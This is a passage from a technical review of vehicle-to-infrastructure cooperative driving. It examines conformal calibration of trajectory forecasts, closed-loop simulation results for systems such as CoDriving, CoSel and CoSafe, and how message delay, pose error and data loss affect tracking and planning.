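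Only the fused network was calibrated, so the experiment doesn't show whether roadside data made the prediction regions smaller. Calibrating the vehicle-only baseline on the same scenes would show this, and the difference in their area at equal coverage would be more useful to a planner than a difference in minFDE.

### Average coverage and hidden road users

Average coverage can conceal much worse results for a few road users, just as average forecast error can. Suppose a tenth of road users are mostly hidden from the vehicle. If the forecast regions contain 95% of the visible road users' paths and 45% of the hidden ones', coverage across all road users is 90%.

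V2INet's best regions are likely to miss some road users more often than others. With the L1 and L2 scores, the threshold at each time step is the same for every road user, so a cyclist observed for half a second gets a region of the same size as a car tracked for 5 s. The forecast for the cyclist is probably worse, so the region is more likely to miss the cyclist's actual position. Chen and colleagues do not report how coverage varies with visibility.

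No calibration method can guarantee exact coverage for each individual case without assumptions about the data, as Barber, Candès and colleagues explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019). Coverage can be guaranteed for each of a few groups, and Angelopoulos and Bates describe a simple way to do this by calibrating each group separately. Engineers could group road users by how complete their vehicle histories are, but hidden road users are scarce in the recordings. With 100 calibration cases instead of 1,000, the true coverage of a 90% region could easily be anywhere from 84% to 96%.

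Shu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees*, grouped forecasts by driving situation and used the copula method on nuPlan, a large set of recorded drives. At a 90% coverage target, the average region was 96 m² with 97% coverage in normal driving, and 691 m² with 92% coverage at intersections. A single threshold for both situations would have been much too tight at intersections, where most roadside sensors are. A region of 691 m² has the same area as a circle with a radius of about 15 m, so a region large enough to meet the coverage target may be of little use to a car crossing an intersection.

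Grouping does not help a pedestrian whom the system has never detected. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026), which calibrates forecasts for a robot's planner, states that its guarantee covers only the objects and times included in the calibration. It also counts a missing forecast for one of those objects as an infinite error. With a 90% coverage target, this rule would make every region infinite once more than a tenth of the calibration cases lacked a forecast. Infinite regions are impractical for driving, but the rule prevents good coverage figures for detected road users from obscuring failures to detect others.

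### New junctions, failed sensors and changed delays

V2INet's calibration and test cases came from the same set of recordings, which makes exchangeability plausible. Using the thresholds at a new junction removes that assurance, although coverage does not necessarily fall. When Long and colleagues calibrated their simple predictor in Boston and tested it in Singapore, the errors hardly changed. But coverage dropped from 90% to 67% when they calibrated on cars going straight and tested on turning cars. Moving to a junction with more turning traffic could therefore be a bigger problem than moving to a new city.

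A shift can also make the regions too large. In *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026), thresholds set on slow traffic covered 99.8% of fast traffic, because fast cars mostly drove straight. The paper concludes that a change of speed never causes under-coverage, but it reports only the slow-to-fast test. Thresholds set on fast traffic would presumably be too small for slow traffic.

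Engineers can enlarge the regions to allow for a shift. This restored coverage for the turning cars to above 90%, but increased the radius from 20 m to between 30 and 37 m. Engineers must also specify in advance how large the shift could be, and they would have to guess this for a junction where nobody has collected data. *When Environments Shift* (2026), which uses such regions for planning, also requires the size of the shift to be specified in advance.

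When a roadside sensor fails, the predictor loses an input. *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values* (Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem in general, using synthetic and hospital data. Average coverage holds if inputs go missing as often in use as they did in calibration, but coverage falls sharply in cases that lack the most informative input. For a hidden road user, that input is the roadside track. The paper's remedy is to delete the same input from the calibration cases and compute new thresholds. A vehicle could store one set of thresholds for use with roadside data and another for use without it.

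The simplest version of this remedy assumes that failures are random, but roadside tracks probably go missing more often in heavy rain or dense traffic, when forecasting is also harder. *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction* (Fan, Park and colleagues, 2025) and *Beyond Imputation* (2026) extend the guarantees to inputs that do not go missing at random, though neither is about traffic forecasts.

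A change in delay is harder to notice because the messages keep arriving. V2X-Seq's forecasting task has no delay, so thresholds derived from it don't account for one. Suppose forecast errors along the road follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 m, so a 90% region extends 1.64 m each way. For a car moving at 10 m/s, an uncorrected delay of 100 ms shifts the forecast by 1 m and cuts coverage to about 74%. A delay of 200 ms cuts it to 36%. Calibrating with realistic delays would help, as long as the delays in use stay similar to those used for calibration.

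The planner can also break the calibration. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) points out that a car that avoids the predicted regions drives differently from the car that collected the data, and other road users respond to the change. It proposes collecting new data with the new planner, recalibrating, and repeating until the regions stop changing. This is feasible in simulation but slow and possibly risky on real roads.

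Conformal prediction can also calibrate an earlier stage of a cooperative system. *Collaborative Multi-Object Tracking with Conformal Uncertainty Propagation* (2023) uses it to calibrate the uncertainty of shared detections, which is then fed into a Kalman filter. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* recommends continually recording the squared distance between each new detection and the track's predicted position, in units of the expected error. For positions on a plane, the average should be about 2, and a persistently higher value means that the stated uncertainty is too small.

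Shu and colleagues propose, but have not tested, having a roadside unit record where each road user actually went, compare that with the vehicle's forecast, and keep updating the thresholds for its own junction. The thresholds would adapt to local traffic, but the comparison might not reveal the unit's own errors. If a 1° heading error shifts both the roadside track used in the forecast and the recorded outcome by 1.05 m, the shift cancels when the software compares them. The calibrated region can then look accurate even though it is a metre out of place on the road.

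## Collision results from closed-loop driving simulation

An accurate forecast with reliable uncertainty estimates prevents a collision only if the planner acts on it. Open-loop tests can't show whether the planner does, so researchers run whole driving systems in closed-loop simulators and count collisions. In the most informative of these tests, roadside data improved driving modestly on ordinary simulated routes, but prevented far more collisions when the car's own sensors could not detect pedestrians at all.

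### Lower error, worse driving

Average error gives every forecast the same weight. Suppose predictor A is off by 1 m in each of 1,000 forecasts, while predictor B is off by 0.9 m in 999 of them and by 5 m for a pedestrian who steps into the road. B has the lower average error, 0.904 m, but a car that relies on B may hit the pedestrian. The direction of an error also matters. Placing a pedestrian 1 m too far along the pavement is usually harmless, but predicting that they will stay on the kerb when they step 1 m into the road can be dangerous.

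A planner can also fail to use a better forecast. Many planners learn by imitating recorded driving, in which the driver mostly carries on as before, so a network can achieve low error by keeping its current speed without learning when to brake. Small steering errors also add up in real driving, until the car is somewhere the recorded driver never was. An open-loop test doesn't show whether the system can recover.

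*Roadside-Cooperative Autonomous Driving* compared cooperative planners in open-loop and closed-loop tests. UniMM-V2X had the lowest open-loop path error, 1.03 m. In closed-loop simulation, its driving score was only 49.3 out of 100, compared with 56.8 for CoDriving and 76.0 for AURORA, the paper's own system. UniMM-V2X was designed for recorded data, and the AURORA team had to add a controller before it could drive, which may explain some of the difference.

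### V2Xverse: one car and a nearby roadside unit

*Towards Collaborative Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) introduces CoDriving and V2Xverse, a test platform built on the CARLA driving simulator. The car drives 67 routes, averaging 412 m, through a simulated town excluded from the training data. The traffic lights are off, some pedestrians ignore the traffic, and others come out from behind parked vehicles as the car approaches. Roadside units, each with four cameras and a lidar, stand along the route, and the car can communicate with one at a time.

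The main result is the driving score. If $R_n$ is the percentage of route $n$ that the car completes and $P_n$ is the product of its penalties for collisions and other infractions, the score over $N$ routes is

$$\text{DS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}R_nP_n .$$

A difference in driving score can reflect safety, progress or both. For example, if hitting a pedestrian halves the score, a car that completes its route but hits a pedestrian gets 50, the same as a car that stops halfway and hits nobody.

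CoDriving sends network features only for areas near the car's planned path that are likely to contain a road user. Liu and colleagues compared it with other sharing methods, using the same planner design for each. Path errors differed little, from 0.619 m for CoDriving to 0.636 m without sharing, but driving scores ranged from 77.2 to 33.8. Sharing detected objects gave a slightly larger path error than sharing features with F-Cooper or V2X-ViT, but a better driving score.

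Those driving scores did not replicate well when Li, Que and colleagues (2026), in *CoSel*, reran the systems with their published weights on 85 combinations of route and scenario from the same platform. The table also includes TCP, a separately designed planner that uses only the vehicle's data.

| System | Roadside sends | Score, Liu and colleagues | Score, Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
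| No fusion | Nothing | 33.8 | 55.8 |
| V2X-ViT | Network features | 39.4 | 52.0 |
| F-Cooper | Network features | 44.0 | 50.8 |
| Late fusion | Detected objects | 52.4 | 63.2 |
| Early fusion | Raw sensor data | 59.1 | 56.7 |
| CoDriving | Selected network features | 77.2 | 59.1 |
| TCP | Nothing | 47.5 | 66.7 |

In the rerun, CoDriving's advantage over the version without sharing shrank from 43.3 points to 3.3. Harder routes alone can't explain this, because the version without sharing scored much higher than before. F-Cooper and V2X-ViT fell below the version without sharing. Sharing detected objects gave a clear gain in both tests, which is some evidence in favor of this simpler message.

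The benefit also depended on the type of sensor. In the original test, sharing raised CoDriving's score by 43.3 points with lidar but by only 6.2 points with cameras, from 38.9 to 45.1.

### MDrive: better perception does not always improve planning

*MDrive* (Coscoy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests cooperation in 225 CARLA scenarios, each with up to eight connected vehicles. It rebuilds 67 of them from real recordings in the V2XPnP dataset and takes 46 from InterDrive, an earlier benchmark of conflicts between vehicles. The other 112 involve interactions such as merging, roundabouts and pedestrian crossings. A language model generated 100 of these, and the remaining 12 follow common crash types identified by NHTSA.

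Cooperative systems generally drove better than single-vehicle systems. Sharing sensor data improved perception but did not always improve planning. Negotiation between vehicles improved planning overall but made it worse in complex, dense traffic. Mobility Lab's *MDrive* (2026), which announced a public challenge based on the benchmark, had predicted that cooperation would help most in occluded scenes and dense merging traffic.

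A shared detection makes no difference if the car would have braked anyway or if the road user is far from its path, and a false detection can make the car stop unnecessarily. MDrive's software can connect four cooperative detectors to the same simple planner to separate perception from planning. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), a survey, describes this separation as one of the benchmark's strengths. *CoVLM-Bench* (2026), a test of question answering and planning on real recordings, cites MDrive's finding as its reason for scoring understanding and decisions separately.

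MDrive mainly tests groups of connected vehicles, so its results apply less directly to a car that receives data from a single roadside unit.

### CoSel: roadside data as a check on the plan

CoSel avoids having to teach the planner what to do with roadside data. The planner receives only the vehicle's own data, both in training and while driving. Li and colleagues use the roadside data afterwards, to choose among the trajectories the planner has proposed:

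1. The planner combines possible paths with possible speed profiles, always including a full stop, and marks one combination as its choice.
2. A separate predictor takes recent detections from the vehicle and the roadside unit. For each detected road user, it estimates the probability that they exist and six possible paths over the next 4 s.
3. A selector calculates how likely each candidate is to avoid a collision. It keeps the planner's choice if that is safe enough, and otherwise takes the nearest candidate that is.

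The selector repeats this five times a second. It tries a different speed on the same path before it tries a different path.

For candidate $c$, the probability of avoiding a collision is

$$P_c=\prod_{i}\Big[(1-e_i)+e_i\sum_{m}w_{im}\,s_c(i,m)\Big].$$

Here $e_i$ is the probability that road user $i$ exists, and $w_{im}$ is the probability that they take path $m$. The term $s_c(i,m)$ is 1 if the candidate avoids road user $i$ on path $m$ and 0 otherwise. A candidate passes if it meets the chance constraint $P_c\ge1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is the acceptable risk. Li and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.3, so $P_c$ must be at least 0.7.

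Suppose a pedestrian is standing behind a kiosk, and only the roadside unit detects them. The predictor gives a 90% probability that the pedestrian exists. Given that they exist, it gives a 40% probability to staying put, 40% to crossing quickly and 20% to crossing slowly. The planner's preferred plan is to continue at 8 m/s, but the vehicle would then hit the pedestrian if they crossed at either speed. If it slowed to 4 m/s, it would hit them only if they crossed slowly.

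| Candidate | Calculation | Probability of no collision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue at 8 m/s | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 | 0.46 | Fails |
| Slow to 4 m/s | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 | 0.82 | Passes |
| Stop | 0.1 + 0.9 × 1 | 1.00 | Passes |

The car slows to 4 m/s because, of the candidates that pass, that is the closest to the planner's choice. Without the roadside message, the formula has no term for the pedestrian, so it assigns a probability of 1 to continuing at 8 m/s.

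The same formula shows how the method depends on the roadside detector. If the predictor gives only a 40% probability that the pedestrian exists, continuing at 8 m/s scores $0.6+0.4\times0.4=0.76$ and the car doesn't slow down. Duplicate reports make the car more cautious, because CoSel doesn't merge two outside reports of a road user whom the car itself can't detect. If two senders report the same pedestrian, slowing to 4 m/s scores $0.82^2\approx0.67$ and fails, so the car stops. This can happen in MDrive but not in the V2Xverse test, which has only one sender.

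A 30% risk is less dangerous than it sounds because it assumes the vehicle keeps to the same candidate for 4 s, and the selector can switch to braking after 0.2 s. The predictor also overestimates risks of this size. In two simulated towns used for validation, test trajectories with a predicted risk of 35% led to a collision 24% of the time.

Li and colleagues add a stricter rule for pedestrians who are already walking. Besides considering their predicted paths, the selector treats it as certain that they will continue at the same speed and in the same direction. If no candidate passes, the selector searches for one that the car could follow for another 0.4 s and still brake safely.

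### What roadside data added on simulated routes

On the 85 V2Xverse combinations, the planner alone had a driving score of 57.6. Adding a safety check that selects among the planner's candidates using only the vehicle's own detections raised the score to 62.9, and adding roadside detections raised it to 70.7. About 40% of the improvement therefore came from the safety check without roadside data.

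The roadside gain of 7.8 points has a 95% confidence interval of 0.3 to 15.5, so it could be close to zero. The interval accounts for differences between routes but not between repeated runs, because the team ran each system only once. The 85 combinations also use only 58 distinct routes, so some of the results are probably related, which could make the true interval wider.

The gain may also come more from the car getting further along its routes than from driving more safely. The car got stuck or ran out of time on 28 routes without roadside detections and on 18 with them. If ten routes that would have ended halfway were instead completed without infractions, that alone would add $10\times50/85\approx5.9$ points.

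There is better evidence that the roadside unit gave earlier warnings. In 303 episodes, road users reported only by the roadside unit made the planner's choice too risky. In 73% of these episodes, the car's own detections confirmed the conflict within 6 s, typically after 1.4 s. In the earlier stopping-distance example, less than 0.25 s of extra warning would have prevented the collision.

Better forecasts also improved the driving score, which fell from 70.7 to 66.5 when constant-velocity extrapolation replaced the predictor. In the validation towns, extrapolation had almost three times the predictor's forecast error. Of the trajectories rated as having no risk, 8.9% led to a collision with extrapolation, compared with 2.8% with the predictor. Lower forecast error can therefore improve driving when the forecasts directly determine which plans the car may follow.

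Collisions per kilometre can also mislead, because an overly cautious planner can keep the rate low without reaching its destination. TCP, which used no roadside data, hit 2.71 pedestrians per kilometre, compared with 3.04 for CoSel, but it got stuck or ran out of time on 41 of the 85 routes. Its driving score of 66.7 was still higher than that of every cooperative system except CoSel, so a good vehicle-only planner can matter more than a roadside unit.

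These rates are far higher than on any real road because the routes include many staged hazards. In one type of scenario, a pedestrian runs at 3 m/s in the lane behind the car and catches up with it if it slows down. Of CoSel's 31 collisions with road users, ten involved someone hitting the car from behind, and nine happened while the car was almost stationary.

The simulated roadside unit also has an easier task than a real one. The simulator repeatedly places it 12 m ahead of the car, on the right side of the road and 7.5 m up, so the car never leaves its coverage. Messages arrive without delay or loss, and positions have no alignment error. Li and colleagues list these ideal conditions as a limitation of the study. Tests with delayed or false messages show how much of the benefit remains under less ideal conditions.

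### Masking pedestrians from the car's sensors

On the V2Xverse routes, the car is typically 35 m away when a pedestrian starts walking towards its path. At the speed limit of 8 m/s, it has more than 4 s to respond, so these routes seldom test sudden hazards. Li and colleagues therefore staged 72 shorter scenarios, in which this distance is typically 12 m. In 40 of them, a pedestrian steps out from behind a kiosk, parked truck or van. Eight involve conflicts with vehicles, and the remaining 24 are controls, such as scenarios in which a pedestrian walks away from the road.

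To isolate the roadside unit's contribution, the team then edited the car's camera images and lidar data to remove every pedestrian within 40 m. CoSel collided in 19 scenarios with roadside detections and in 51 without them, about the same as the planner alone (50). CoDriving, which receives neural network features from the roadside, collided in 32.

This is the clearest evidence in these simulations that roadside data can prevent collisions with road users the car can't detect. The learned forecasts seem to account for most of the effect, since the count rose only from 19 to 26 without the stricter rule for walking pedestrians.

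But the masked test exaggerates ordinary occlusion, because masked pedestrians stay invisible even directly in front of the car, while a pedestrian hidden behind a truck becomes visible after stepping out. The large difference between CoSel and CoDriving almost disappeared when the car's sensors worked normally, with CoSel having collisions in 17 scenarios and CoDriving in 19.

In an open-loop replay of 30 of the step-out scenarios, the selector detected the danger 1.6 s before the expected collision when it had roadside data and 1.2 s before when it did not. It missed the danger in three cases with roadside data and five without. The extra 0.4 s is useful, but a much smaller benefit than the masked test suggests.

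Early detection did not prevent every collision. In 18 of the step-out scenarios, the pedestrian entered the car's lane about 1 s after becoming visible to the car. Stopping from 5 m/s takes about 1.1 s, so roadside data should help most in these cases. CoSel still had collisions in nine of them, even though the roadside unit covered the area.

In 14 of the 17 collisions with normal sensors, the planner's choice had exceeded the risk limit at some point in the last 3 s, so the selector had usually detected the danger but failed to avoid the collision. The simulated pedestrians follow a script and don't react to the car. In nine of the 13 pedestrian collisions, the pedestrian walked into the car's right side as it passed. A real pedestrian might have stopped, or stepped back into the path of a car that was steering around them.

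### Training data without hidden hazards

Li and colleagues offer an explanation for why planners that receive fused features often ignore them. They examined 7,158 events in V2Xverse training drives in which the "expert", a program with full knowledge of the scene, braked for a road user. The car's sensors had a view of that road user in 97.7% of the events. In only 106 events did the roadside unit have a view when the car did not:

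- 36 involved a road user ahead, but the car had seen the same one at least 4 s earlier and lost sight of them for a single frame
- 47 involved someone behind the car
- 23 involved someone beside it

The training drives have plenty of braking and plenty of roadside data, but the expert did not brake steadily in any of the events for someone ahead whom only the roadside unit could see. A planner that imitates this expert can therefore reproduce the braking without using roadside data.

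Before developing CoSel, the team tried feature fusion with an earlier version of the planner. In one attempt, fused roadside features reduced the average path error by 0.026 m, but the share of cases in which the planner slowed down when the expert braked fell by 4.8 percentage points.

Another experiment replaced the roadside data with data from a different moment. The planned speed changed as much as it had with the correct data, so the planner was responding to the presence of the data, not its content. In closed-loop tests, a planner trained with fused features scored 6.7 points lower than one trained without them, with an interval of 0.1 to 13.0. The two planners also had different training schedules, so fusion may not be the only cause.

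A predictor is easier to train for hidden road users because it doesn't need examples of drivers reacting to them. The team takes a road user that both the car and the roadside unit detected, deletes the car's detections, and trains the predictor on the path the road user actually took. Each recorded scene can provide many training examples.

The scarcity of examples doesn't rule out feature fusion. An earlier system, COOPERNAUT, learned to drive with fused data in scenarios designed so that the shared view decided the outcome. The count also covers only drives that Li and colleagues collected with V2Xverse's scripts. Real traffic might contain more useful examples, but only if the human driver somehow knew about the hidden road user and braked.

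### Seeing more and coordinating better

Driving scores and collision counts don't distinguish the benefit of revealing hidden road users from the benefit of coordinating cars. For example, two autonomous cars may reach a junction without signals at the same time, each with a clear view of the other. If both plan to go first, they may collide, and if both wait, neither moves. A roadside unit can prevent both outcomes by giving one car priority, even if it detects nothing the cars can't.

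In *CoSafe* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the roadside unit can override a car's plan. Each connected car sends the unit its position, speed, planned path and network features. The unit combines these with its own sensor data, predicts how other road users will move over the next 3 s, and checks for four hazards: a collision, a missed stop signal, a deadlock between vehicles, and a car that has stalled in traffic.

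If it finds one, it generates alternative paths for the unsafe cars and chooses a compatible set, with braking as the fallback. The unsafe cars follow the new paths, and the rest keep their own plans.

Wang and colleagues connected CoSafe to seven driving systems and tested them on InterDrive. On average, safety violations fell by 87.8% and driving scores rose by 70%. But *CoLMDriver* (2025) introduced InterDrive as a set of ten types of challenging interaction between vehicles, so much of CoSafe's benefit could come from deciding who goes first. The 87.8% reduction is the combined effect of roadside sensors, shared plans and central control, so it doesn't show how much the roadside sensors contribute.

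CoSafe also identified unsafe cars with an F₃ score of 0.93, which weights missed cases much more heavily than false alarms. A system that found 99% of the unsafe cars would get that score even if 40% of its interventions were unnecessary. Wang and colleagues describe CoSafe as working with any driving software, but every car must send network features in a layout that the roadside network can use. Their safety argument also depends on accurate shared perception and prediction.

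CoSel's results better separate the benefit of seeing more from the benefit of coordination. In the V2Xverse test, one car receives detections from one roadside unit and doesn't coordinate with other cars, so the 7.8-point improvement comes from the additional observations. On InterDrive, CoSel also uses other cars' detections and plans, and all cars follow a common order of priority. Without these messages, 21 of 175 cars collided with another vehicle, and with them eight did. This is a reduction of 7.4 per 100 cars (interval 1.1 to 13.9), but here too the messages both let cars see more and help them coordinate.

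Li and colleagues also compared driving scores across the three parts of MDrive. The scores for TCP, CoLMDriver and CoDriving are the ones Coscoy and colleagues published.

| System | Cooperation | InterDrive | Interaction | Rebuilt recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | None | 83.6 | 75.8 | 71.0 |
| CoLMDriver | Negotiation in natural language | 85.3 | 67.9 | 78.3 |
| CoDriving | Network features | 84.0 | 79.1 | 85.0 |
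| CoSel's planner alone | None | 86.0 | 76.9 | 83.7 |
| CoSel | Detections, plans and priority | 89.6 | 80.5 | 87.3 |

CoLMDriver scored slightly higher than TCP on InterDrive but much lower on the more varied interaction scenarios. This is consistent with MDrive's finding about negotiation in complex traffic, although the two systems' different planners may also contribute.

CoSel improved its own planner's score in all three parts, but its safety record was mixed. On the interaction scenarios, collisions with static objects fell from 5.7 to 0.9 per 100 cars, but collisions with vehicles rose from 5.7 to 7.0, and the number of cars leaving the road rose from 6.3 to 11.5.

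### VIPS: testing plans on altered recordings

Tests on recorded traffic could show whether these gains depend on staged hazards. The VIPS benchmark (Cho, Kang and colleagues, ECCV 2026) applies pseudo-simulation to planning with roadside data. Its cooperative planner, *CoS-V2X*, builds on SparseDrive and uses six cameras across the vehicle and the roadside. The team evaluated it on V2X-Real, a dataset recorded with two connected vehicles and two roadside units.

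*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) introduced the method for single vehicles. In the first stage, the planner receives a real recording and proposes a 4 s path, which a simulated car follows without further input. Other vehicles react to the car, but pedestrians keep to their recorded paths. The second stage uses artificial views of the scene from slightly different positions, headings and speeds. The score gives the most weight to views close to where the planner's path would have taken the car. This tests, without a full interactive simulation, whether the planner can recover from its own errors.

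Scores from *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* agreed better with closed-loop results than those from the best open-loop method ($R^2$ of 0.8 against 0.7, where 1 is perfect agreement). That result is for single-vehicle planning, and the method is harder to apply under occlusion. Moving the car half a metre to the left in the artificial images may reveal part of a pedestrian behind a truck, so the images must show the edges of the hidden area accurately. Because the pedestrian keeps to the recorded path, the test can't show whether they would have stopped when the car slowed down.

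## Tests with late, misplaced, missing or false roadside data

In the simulations where roadside data prevented the most collisions, every message arrived instantly and every position was exact. On real roads, radio links delay and lose messages, sensor mounts shift, and detectors make mistakes. *Research Challenges and Progress in the End-to-End V2X Cooperative Autonomous Driving Competition* (2025) notes that most current solutions assume perfect message delivery, and *CoInfra* describes a similar gap in research on feature sharing. In most of the tests that do add faults, fusion still outperforms the vehicle's sensors alone. But the faults are often mild, and some planners may tolerate them only because they rely little on the roadside data.

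### Late data and tracking

V2X-Seq's tracking benchmark is the clearest test of delay, because it compares several levels of sharing with a vehicle-only baseline. Its score, MOTA (multiple object tracking accuracy), is

$$\text{MOTA}=1-\frac{\text{missed objects}+\text{false detections}+\text{identity switches}}{\text{true objects}},$$

with each count added up over all frames. If 1,000 true objects produce 300 misses, 100 false detections and 20 identity switches, MOTA is 58%.

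Yu and colleagues used lidar data from the vehicle and the roadside, and delivered the roadside data either immediately or 200 ms late. The last column gives the share of the improvement over using only the vehicle's data that remained when the roadside data was late.

| What the roadside sends | MOTA, no delay | MOTA, 200 ms late | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39.3% | 39.3% | – |
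| Raw lidar points | 56.0% | 51.3% | 72% |
| Network features | 54.8% | 48.4% | 59% |
| Detected objects | 53.2% | 50.3% | 79% |
| Network features with feature flow | 54.8% | 52.3% | 84% |

Every fused version still beat the vehicle alone by at least nine points, but the delay changed their order. Plain features were 1.6 points better than detected objects with no delay and 1.9 points worse at 200 ms. The fusion network learned from aligned features, so it probably handles a moving car badly when the two views place it in different cells.

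Feature flow corrects for the delay by extrapolating the features themselves. In FF-Tracking, Yu and colleagues' system, the roadside network uses its recent frames to compute a feature grid $F_0$ and a second grid $F_1$, which estimates how fast each number is changing. The vehicle then calculates

$$F(t)=F_0+t\,F_1,$$

where $t$ is the age of the data. Suppose a feature is 1 where there is a car and 0 elsewhere, and a car is leaving cell A for cell B, which it will reach in 200 ms. $F_1$ could then be −5 per second in A and +5 in B. After 200 ms, the formula correctly gives 0 in A and 1 in B. After 100 ms it gives 0.5 in both, and after 400 ms it gives −1 and 2, which correspond to nothing on the road. Real features are less tidy than this, but the example shows why a straight-line correction suits short delays best.

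FF-Tracking sends 1.2 MB/s, about twice as much data as plain features. Yu and colleagues also gave it 20 extra rounds of training with random delays and describe no such training for the plain version, so part of its 3.9-point advantage may come from training on late data. The benchmark software merged detected objects by distance, apparently without first moving them along at their last known velocity to correct for the delay. That correction takes only a few extra bytes per object and might well have closed the two-point gap between detected objects and feature flow.

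Longer delays reduce accuracy more. In *CoopTrack* (2025), a system that shares one learned summary per object, roadside data arriving 500 ms late lowered the detection score by 15.3% and the tracking score by 31.8%. A feature-flow module reduced these losses to 3.8% and 6.8%. The tracking score probably falls further because a displaced detection can also fail to match its object's track, which then breaks.

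### How late data is on a real link

Delays on real vehicle radio links can exceed half a second. According to *Fresh, Not Full* (2026), a system called CoSDH took 893 ms to receive 178.5 kB of messages from three other observers on such links. That is 1.6 megabits per second, the same rate per link that *Assemble the Puzzle* (2025) uses for CooperScene, a dataset that includes recordings of real link capacity.

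At this rate, V2XPnP's 34 kB message would take about 170 ms, not the 10–20 ms its developers estimated. A list of 16 detected objects at 44 bytes each would take under 4 ms. Message size therefore largely determines how late a message is, and comparisons that assume the same delay for every level of sharing give larger messages an unfair advantage.

*Fresh, Not Full* also found that a delay of one frame caused about half of the accuracy loss of a delay of eight frames. This is likely due to the scoring rule, which counted a detection only if its box overlapped the true one with a score of at least 0.7. For a car 4.5 m long, this allows an error of about 0.8 m along its length. A car moving at 10 m/s covers 1 m in one frame of 0.1 s, so a delay of one frame can turn a correct detection into a miss, and any further delay leaves it a miss. Parked cars are unaffected. Forecasts that are scored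 as correct if they end within 2 m of the truth will seem far more tolerant of delay.

To compensate for the delay, the system follows its large message with a small one that arrives on time. The receiver predicts how the features have changed. Verifying a prediction takes about one byte, whereas resending the feature takes twelve. On a diagnostic subset, prediction without verification lowered the detection score by 6.7 points.

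Another approach is to process late data as of the time it was captured. *APLaW-V2X* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) keeps a short history of the vehicle's internal picture of the scene. When a roadside message arrives, the software restores the picture from just before the message's data was captured, adds that data, and replays everything the vehicle has observed since. Suppose a roadside sensor reports that a van was moving at 10 m/s half a second ago, and the vehicle's own camera has since recorded it braking. Simple extrapolation would put the van 5 m further on, but replay can account for the braking.

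When a pedestrian is still hidden, the method has no later observations to replay and has to rely on its learned model of how the scene changes. It also needs correct timestamps, because if the roadside clock is wrong, replay inserts accurate data at the wrong time.

### Faults in forecasting tests

Tracking scores don't measure how faulty data affects forecasts. Zhang and colleagues tested three versions of Co-MTP on V2X-Seq, first with position errors of 0.2 m and then with a delay of 0.5 s. The table gives minFDE in metres.

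| Input to Co-MTP | No fault | 0.2 m position error | 0.5 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle tracks only | 1.60 | – | – |
| Merged tracks | 1.46 | 1.54 | 1.52 |
| Merged tracks and all roadside tracks | 1.34 | 1.36 | 1.36 |
| The same, with roadside forecasts and the ego plan | 1.15 | 1.23 | 1.18 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that all three versions are robust, and none of them does worse than the vehicle-only result. But the simplest version, which merges tracks, is more fragile than this suggests. Merging reduced the prediction error by only 0.13 m, and a position error of 0.2 m removed 55% of that gain. If the loss grew in proportion to the position error, merging would stop helping at roughly 0.36 m. A heading error of a third of a degree produces about that much position error at 60 m from the roadside sensor.

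The version that also receives the original roadside tracks lost only 8% of its benefit. Having both tracks may let the network detect a disagreement that merging would hide. The complete version lost 18%, but part of its benefit comes from a plan based on the recorded future, and the added errors presumably did not affect that plan.

The delay result depends on how delay was simulated. A car travelling at 10 m/s covers 5 m in half a second, yet a half-second delay raised the errors by only 0.02 to 0.05 m. The network probably received correctly timestamped tracks that lacked their last half-second, and the vehicle's own observations could fill most of that gap. Wrong timestamps, or a target that only the roadside sensors can detect, would be a much harder test.

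Abdel Madjid and colleagues tested the combined effect of delay and message loss on forecasts shared between vehicles, using their radio model, which loses up to 10% of messages. On V2V4Real's test recordings, the gains in the share of road users predicted to within 0.5 m fell from 1.69 and 1.22 percentage points to 1.59 and 1.13. Timestamped forecasts thus kept more than 90% of a small benefit at delays of around 50 ms.

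Zhou and colleagues report that V2XPnP also remained robust with delays of 100 to 500 ms and pose errors of up to 1 m and 1°.

### Planners that hardly react

Roadside messages reduced OmniV2X's average path error by only about 0.05 m. When Peng and colleagues delayed the messages by 500 ms, the error stayed at 0.853 m. When they instead dropped 30% of the objects and added detection errors of 0.5 m, it rose to 0.869 m. The increase is small, but it removes roughly a third of the improvement the messages had provided.

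Peng and colleagues also added errors to the ego vehicle's own pose and describe the system as highly robust to errors below 1 m and 0.1 radians. An error of 0.1 radians (5.7°) shifts the estimated position of an object 30 m away by 3 m, which could place a pedestrian who is on the pavement in the middle of the lane. A planner that used roadside positions to time its braking would probably react to such a shift.

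A flat error curve can therefore mean that a planner copes well with bad data, or that it hardly uses the content of the data, like the planner that Li and colleagues tested with roadside data from the wrong moment. They ran their masked-pedestrian test with ideal messages. Repeating it with bad data could separate the two explanations, because roadside data clearly affected the outcome of that test.

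Sharing data appears to increase CoDriving's average path error, compared with not sharing, once pose noise passes a level somewhere between 0.2 and 0.4. *Defer to Plan* added random pose errors to CoDriving and found that its path error rose from 0.618 m without them to 0.625, 0.644 and 0.652 m at noise levels of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. In the original CoDriving experiments, by Liu and colleagues, the same planner design without any sharing had an error of 0.636 m. These figures come from two studies, but the studies' results for CoDriving without added errors differ by only a millimetre.

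Over the same range, the error of the planner that *Defer to Plan* proposes rose from 0.599 to 0.623 m, and a delay of 600 ms raised the error by only 2.3%. The paper attributes this to the planner's attention shifting towards the vehicle's own features when the roadside features are misaligned. Path error remains a weak guide to safety in either case, as Liu and colleagues' driving scores showed.

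*When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested cooperative detectors on recorded data and in a driving simulator. The systems were not robust to communication interference in the simulator, and more perception errors could lead to more driving violations. Unlike a recording, a closed-loop simulation can also reproduce how a late detection leaves the car closer to the hazard and moving faster than it should be.

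Fusion can also become worse than no fusion without any added fault, as it did with the roadside radar in Helsinki.

### Lost messages and fallback

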